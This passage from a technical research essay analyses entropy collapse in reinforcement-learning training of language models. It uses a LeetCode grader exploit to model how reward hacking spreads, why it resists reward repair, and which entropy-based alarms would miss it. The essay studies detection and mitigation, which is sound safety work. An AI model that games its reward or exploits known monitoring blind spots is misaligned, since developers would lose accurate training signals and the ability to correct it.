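The figures for the LeetCode exploit showed earlier that strategy-level entropy rises until the exploit has half of the rollouts and then falls. Cui's formula gives the speed of this change. With an exploit at share $x$ and a reward gap $D$ over the honest strategy, it becomes

$$\frac{dH}{dt} = -D\,x(1-x)\ln\frac{x}{1-x}.$$

Entropy climbs fastest when the exploit has 18% of the rollouts and falls fastest at 82%. Training on the exploit rewards an unlikely action until the exploit becomes the likely one. If a second exploit later replaces the first, as happened in some of Lyu and colleagues' runs, strategy-level entropy should rise and fall again.

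Training software usually logs entropy per token, which may not show the hump. Suppose every response has 300 tokens and the choice between hacking and honesty happens at one of them. That choice adds at most $\ln 2 = 0.69$ nats to the response's entropy, or 0.0023 nats per token. The next table continues this invented example, comparing an exploit whose text is as varied as the honest text, at 0.30 nats per token, with one whose text is more predictable, at 0.20.

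| Exploit's share | Strategy-level entropy | Token-level, equally varied text | Token-level, more predictable text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09% | 0.007 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.302 | 0.252 |
| 93% | 0.25 | 0.301 | 0.208 |

In the third column the hump is less than 1% of the logged value, so ordinary fluctuations would hide it. The last column has no visible hump because a boilerplate exploit lowers the average as it spreads. Even a small difference in entropy between the two kinds of text distorts the shape. If the exploit's text has only 2 nats less entropy than the honest text over the whole response, whole-response entropy peaks when the exploit makes up 12% of rollouts instead of 50%.

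The two-strategy model predicts the hump. Checking this would require no new training, because strategy-level entropy can be computed from any log that records the exploit's share at each step.

### How far and how fast entropy falls

Cui and colleagues trained 11 open models with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters on math and coding problems. Without an entropy bonus or a penalty for diverging from the starting model, token-level entropy dropped sharply at the beginning of every run and kept falling toward zero. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the improvement in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. The last 1,600 steps accounted for less than 10% of either change.

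Accuracy $R$ on held-out problems followed entropy so closely that two fitted numbers, $a$ and $b$, described each run:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b.$$

When entropy reaches zero, accuracy reaches its ceiling of $b - a$. A curve fitted to the first 36 steps of runs with Qwen2.5 models predicted accuracy over the next 200 steps with an average error of about one percentage point. Three training algorithms produced the same curve. Cui and colleagues conclude that these models trade entropy for reward. They caution that the rule may not be universal, because researchers using other models or training data have seen different patterns.

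Accuracy can improve without entropy collapsing. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter math model with a self-adjusting entropy bonus. The target was the model's entropy before training. Whenever entropy was below the target, the bonus coefficient grew by a fixed amount at each step. Whenever it was above, the coefficient shrank and the bonus switched off. Entropy fell sharply at first, then recovered and hovered around the target. Accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising and ended higher than that of the same model trained without a bonus, whose entropy collapsed.

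They also found that the link between entropy and accuracy depends on the benchmark. Across training, the rank correlation between the two was −0.89 for coding problems, where accuracy rose as entropy fell, but 0.42 for AIME 2024 and 0.63 for a test of instruction following. Cui's curve therefore describes training without intervention, which is still the relevant case for many runs.

Jin and Gao's team conclude, from both a derivation and measurements, that tokens with a positive advantage are the main cause of collapse. This agrees with the dividing line at $e^{-H}$ and complements the finding by Wu and colleagues that responses with negative advantages cause runaway entropy. More updates per batch sped up the change in entropy in whichever direction it was already going, and less varied training problems made collapse worse. Collapse also made the model's confidence a worse guide to whether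 its answers were correct. Before training, it gave correct answers a higher probability than wrong ones. Afterward it was more confident in both, and the gap between them had narrowed.

Verma's book describes entropy collapse in a small run, with a four-billion-parameter model that answers questions by searching. Token-level entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. Verma reports that the rollouts in each group became alike, so their rewards did too, and learning stalled although the training software showed no error. The two entropy values come from the log, but Verma interpolated the curve between them. One practitioner's run can't establish how common this is, but the sequence matches the feedback loop.

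### Collapse without a real reward

Entropy can fall even when the reward is meaningless, which suggests that selection is not the only cause of collapse. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) considers a reward that ignores the response and pays 1 or 0 by a coin flip. Such a reward has no covariance with probability, so Cui's formula predicts constant entropy, but entropy fell in training. Chen and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the formula keeping only first-order terms and, more importantly, leaving out clipping.

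Clipping matters because GRPO usually makes several updates from one batch. GRPO compares each token's new probability with its probability when the model wrote the batch, and with the usual settings it stops pushing the token further once the ratio leaves the range from 0.8 to 1.2. A token that started at 5% reaches the upper limit at 6%, after a small change in its logit, while a token that started at 95% can never reach it because its ratio can't exceed 1.05. The upper limit therefore restricts increases for unlikely tokens in successful responses but not for likely ones, which lowers entropy. The lower limit mainly protects unlikely tokens in failed responses from further cuts, which raises entropy.

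Park and colleagues tested both parts of this explanation. They trained a Qwen model for one update, copied its complete state, and ran the second update from that state with the same data under each of four clipping settings. Adding the upper limit lowered entropy by about 0.0015 nats and adding the lower limit raised it by about 0.0006, so clipping reduced entropy overall. Over whole runs, training with random rewards reduced entropy in models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families, but not in a network with freshly initialized weights, whose next-token choices are nearly uniform.

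Park and colleagues also separated the effect of clipping from that of selection. When they removed the upper clipping limit and kept the lower one, entropy rose under random rewards but still fell under real ones. Collapse therefore does not require a real reward signal, but real rewards cause a separate decline in entropy, which Park and colleagues attribute to training suppressing incorrect reasoning.

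This result weakens the comparison with natural selection in one respect. Genetic drift, the chance loss of variants in a finite population, also reduces diversity without any difference in fitness, but it has no preferred direction, whereas clipping systematically favors what the model already does. Some of the entropy that a model loses before training first samples an exploit is unrelated to which strategies earn reward, and this loss can make the exploit rarer.

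Clipping also slows the spread of an exploit that training has already sampled. If the upper limit let a rare exploit's probability grow by at most 20% per batch, an exploit starting at 0.09% of rollouts would need about 35 batches to reach half of them. In practice growth can be somewhat faster, because clipping removes the incentive to exceed the limit but does not prevent it.

### Does collapse lock an exploit in?

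Suppose a developer discovers an exploit after it has taken over and repairs the grader, so that honest solutions now earn more. In the two-strategy model, the exploit drops to half of the rollouts when its log-odds fall to zero. The table shows how long that takes, in units of $1/\eta$ steps, when honest solutions earn a reward 1 higher than the exploit.

| Exploit's share at the repair | Other rollouts per step of 256 | Time to 50%, natural gradient | Time to 50%, ordinary gradient |
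|---|---|---|---|
| 93% | 18 | 2.6 | 9 |
| 99% | 2.6 | 4.6 | 54 |
| 99.9% | 0.26 | 6.9 | 506 |
| 99.99% | 0.03 | 9.2 | about 5,000 |

Once an exploit dominates, removing it by repairing the reward takes as long as the honest strategy, now rare, needs to take over. Each training step before the repair makes the honest strategy rarer and recovery slower. If the exploit's probability has reached 99.99% by the time the reward is repaired, recovery under ordinary gradients could take longer than most training runs last.

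GRPO scores each response relative to its group, so if all 16 responses to a prompt use the old hack and all now fail, each has an advantage of zero and nothing discourages the hack. Repairing the grader discourages the hack only when another response in the group scores higher. On a LeetCode problem that the model can't solve, an honest attempt that compiles earns 0.5, and so does a hack that compiles under a repaired grader. Training therefore doesn't discourage hacking on that problem, except through spillover from problems the model can solve. When an honest solution does appear among 15 failed hacks, it gets the maximum advantage of 3.75, so the first few successes have a large effect on training.

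The same average share of hacks can also reflect different degrees of collapse. A model that hacks 93% of the time may produce a few honest attempts on every problem, or it may always hack on most problems and never on the rest. In the second case, the model makes no honest attempts on the problems that need them. Khalifa and colleagues' smaller model, which hacked about equally often with and without sampling randomness, looks more like the second case.

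In the closest experiment, Beigi and colleagues switched to an accurate reward when the hacking rate was 40%, and the rate fell to 3%. At 40% there were still plenty of alternatives to reinforce, so this result is weak evidence that the same repair would work on a collapsed model. No published experiment appears to have repaired a reward after an exploit's rate had passed 99%.

For this reason, returning to an earlier checkpoint is probably better than training onward from the collapsed model. In a checkpoint from before the exploit took over, the exploit still has a low share and the honest strategy a high one. Unless the developer fixes the reward first, the exploit will take over again.

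### Falling entropy as an alarm

A sharp drop in entropy is not enough to identify reward hacking. Entropy falls as an exploit spreads from half of the rollouts to all of them, but it falls just as sharply when a model learns to solve the task honestly. In Cui's runs, three quarters of the entropy loss coincided with three quarters of the gain in real accuracy, on tasks the team chose because their checkable answers avoid reward hacking.

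In *Long-MDR*, Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) designed an alarm that distinguishes entropy collapse from learning. They trained a nine-billion-parameter model to research questions on the web, with up to 75 rounds of searching and reading per question. The alarm compares moving averages of entropy and of answer scores, and goes off only if entropy has fallen sharply while the score has stayed flat for several checks in a row. If the score improves as entropy falls, the system treats the fall as learning.

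A rule that compares entropy with reward would miss an exploit during its takeover, because the reward rises while the exploit spreads. In one of Verma's runs, the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell, and under this rule such a run can look like healthy learning. The rule might raise an alarm when the reward levels off, but by then the exploit already dominates. Tai and colleagues built the rule to detect a model that has stopped exploring, so this is not a fault in their design.

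Comparing entropy with held-out accuracy would work better. If a run normally follows Cui's curve and its accuracy then drops well below what the curve predicts for its entropy, something other than learning the task is lowering the entropy. But this test needs an accurate score that the exploit can't inflate. A developer who has one can compare it directly with the training reward, so the entropy adds little.

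Measurements of behavior look more promising than token-level entropy. In several failed runs, Verma found that the number of searches per question jumped about 15 steps before the reward fell. Verma's rule of thumb from these runs is to save a checkpoint and intervene when this number exceeds 1.5 times its usual level. In the coding environment, similar measurements would include how many functions each response defines or whether it mentions the tests. Developers can group responses by such features and track the entropy across the groups without knowing in advance which group is the exploit.

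A rise in strategy-level entropy would be the early signal, since entropy falls only after the exploit accounts for half of the rollouts. When the LeetCode exploit reaches 1% of rollouts, entropy is already eight times its starting value. The signal is noisy because 1% of a batch is two or three responses. Some rises would also come from the model discovering a new honest method, so someone would still have to read the responses in the growing group.

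### What the remedies did

Most attempts to prevent collapse aim at better benchmark scores, and their effect on a known exploit is a matter of inference.

Raising the rollout temperature has not reliably prevented entropy collapse. In the temperature comparisons by Yang, Yang and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues, entropy fell even at the highest fixed temperature. A higher temperature gives more varied samples at the start of training, but policy updates can still remove that variety.

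A fixed entropy bonus is hard to set. Cui and colleagues found that coefficients of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect on a model's entropy, while 0.01 made it explode. A coefficient of 0.005 kept entropy stable but didn't improve accuracy over other methods. Verma also found no fixed bonus that kept the search model's entropy in a useful range. The coefficients Cui and colleagues tested are far below the critical coefficient of 0.13 in the earlier model of a 300-token exploit. That model assumed that every token affects the reward, but in real responses many wording choices don't, so nothing counteracts the bonus on those tokens. Coefficients above 0.1, which a test of faster exploit discovery would need, may therefore be unusable in practice.

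Loosening the upper clipping limit produced conflicting results:

- In Jin and Gao's experiments, raising it from 0.2 to 0.28 prevented collapse, and entropy even increased.
- Park and colleagues removed the limit entirely, and entropy still fell under real rewards, though more slowly.
- Verma found that a looser limit only delayed the collapse, which was misleading because short tests looked like successes.
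- Wu and colleagues report that it averts collapse but that performance later stalls.

The models, tasks and numbers of updates all differed, so the effect of this setting probably depends on what else raises or lowers entropy. Removing the limit helped Park's model solve more problems at least once in 32 attempts (58.5%, compared with 53.5% under the usual limits), but its average accuracy per attempt barely changed.

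Other methods act only on the tokens that contribute most to collapse. For each token, Cui and colleagues multiply how far its log-probability is above the batch average by how far its advantage is above average. This product averaged 0.003 over all tokens and 5.65 over the top 0.02%. Their Clip-Cov method drops a small random selection of tokens with high products from the update, while KL-Cov penalizes changes to the probabilities of the tokens with the highest products. The table gives average accuracy over seven math benchmarks.

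| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6% | 45.8% |
| GRPO with a looser upper limit | 38.8% | 47.2% |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4% | 50.3% |
| KL-Cov | 40.6% | 52.2% |

Most of the highest-scoring tokens are probably unlikely ones in responses that did worse than their group, and these methods protect those tokens from being pushed down further. In a group of eight, the largest possible advantage is 2.47. A token the model was certain of exceeds the average log-probability only by the average entropy, which is usually well under 1 nat, so it can't score 5.65. A token with a probability of 0.3% can reach that score in a response with an advantage of −1.

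Against reward hacking, Clip-Cov would help only once the exploit dominates. A token that starts a rare exploit is unlikely but has a high advantage, so its score is strongly negative, about −25 for a lone hack at a 0.09% rate. Clip-Cov would not clip it, and the exploit would take over as usual. After that, the tokens that start failed honest attempts would be unlikely and have low advantages, so Clip-Cov would slow their disappearance. This would leave more honest attempts to reinforce if the reward is later repaired.

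When Verma combined Clip-Cov with the looser upper limit, entropy settled slowly from about 0.73 to 0.64 by step 750, without collapsing or exploding. This run also had the best accuracy, although the scores dropped by about 7 to 11 points when Verma tested the model on 500 questions per dataset instead of about 36. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) proposes a related method that penalizes changes at low-entropy tokens, more strongly where the covariance is high. The token where a rare exploit begins has very low entropy, so this penalty might also slow the exploit's growth.

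Jin and Gao's team used a simpler method, adjusting the weight of all tokens with positive advantages, and report that it controls entropy while keeping performance competitive. Halving that weight should roughly halve the early growth of a rare exploit, because nearly all of that growth comes from the exploit's own positive advantage. It should slow the growth of a rare honest solution just as much.

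When their alarm went off, Tai and colleagues restored the checkpoint and optimizer state from step 20, raised the entropy coefficient to 0.005 and cut the learning rate by a quarter. Entropy eventually recovered, and the resumed run scored higher on validation questions than the original continuation. The resumed run lasted only five steps, each with 512 long rollouts, and the entropy coefficient and learning rate changed together, so the gain can't be attributed to the bonus alone. The team argues against using a strong bonus from the beginning, because early training already explores enough and the bonus would interfere with learning from new successes.

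Rolling back does not fix a flawed reward. If the flaw remains, the resumed model would start with a lower exploit share, but the stronger entropy bonus could make the exploit grow faster.

### A mutation rate that selection changes

Geneticists distinguish the variety in a population from the rate at which new variety appears. When a useful mutation spreads, it displaces the other variants, an event called a selective sweep. The population is then nearly uniform, but copying errors continue at about the same rate, so variety slowly returns. Mutation rates do evolve. Bacteria with a damaged repair gene make many more errors, and the damaged gene sometimes spreads along with a useful mutation. But the machinery that sets the error rate is largely separate from most traits under selection, so the spread of a trait like drug resistance usually doesn't change that rate.

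In a language model's policy, the same probabilities describe both the current mix of strategies and the chance of departing from it, so an update that favors one strategy reduces the supply of all the others. Cui's formula for the change in entropy follows exactly from Price's equation, a standard result in evolutionary theory under which selection changes the average of a heritable trait by the trait's covariance with fitness. The trait here is the rarity of strategy $i$, $-\ln x_i$. Changes in the strategies' shares also change their rarity, but this effect averages out to zero. Entropy therefore behaves like a population's diversity during a sweep, except that ordinary policy-gradient training has no equivalent of the mutation rate.

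After an exploit takes over, a fixed mutation rate of 0.1% per rollout would keep producing an alternative about once every four steps in batches of 256. If the odds of the exploit instead grow by 25% per step, as they did for the common words in Prime Intellect's stories, then 50 steps after the exploit reaches half of the rollouts, an alternative appears only about once every 270 steps, and the interval keeps growing. Ordinary gradients slow the loss of alternatives but don't keep their share above any minimum.

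Rollout temperature and the entropy bonus don't fully restore a separate mutation rate. At a higher temperature, the probability of sampling alternatives still approaches zero as the dominant strategy's log-odds grow. A bonus small enough to avoid an entropy explosion can leave practically no alternatives.

Drawing a fixed share of rollouts from a frozen copy of the starting model would come closer. At 1%, each batch of 256 would contain two or three responses that training had not influenced, and some would be honest attempts that the trained model no longer makes. The training code couldn't apply full importance weights to these responses, because the trained model gives them almost no probability and the weights would cancel their effect. The frozen copy would also keep producing the LeetCode exploit at its original rate of 0.09%, or about once every 430 steps, even if training had completely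 removed it from the trained model.
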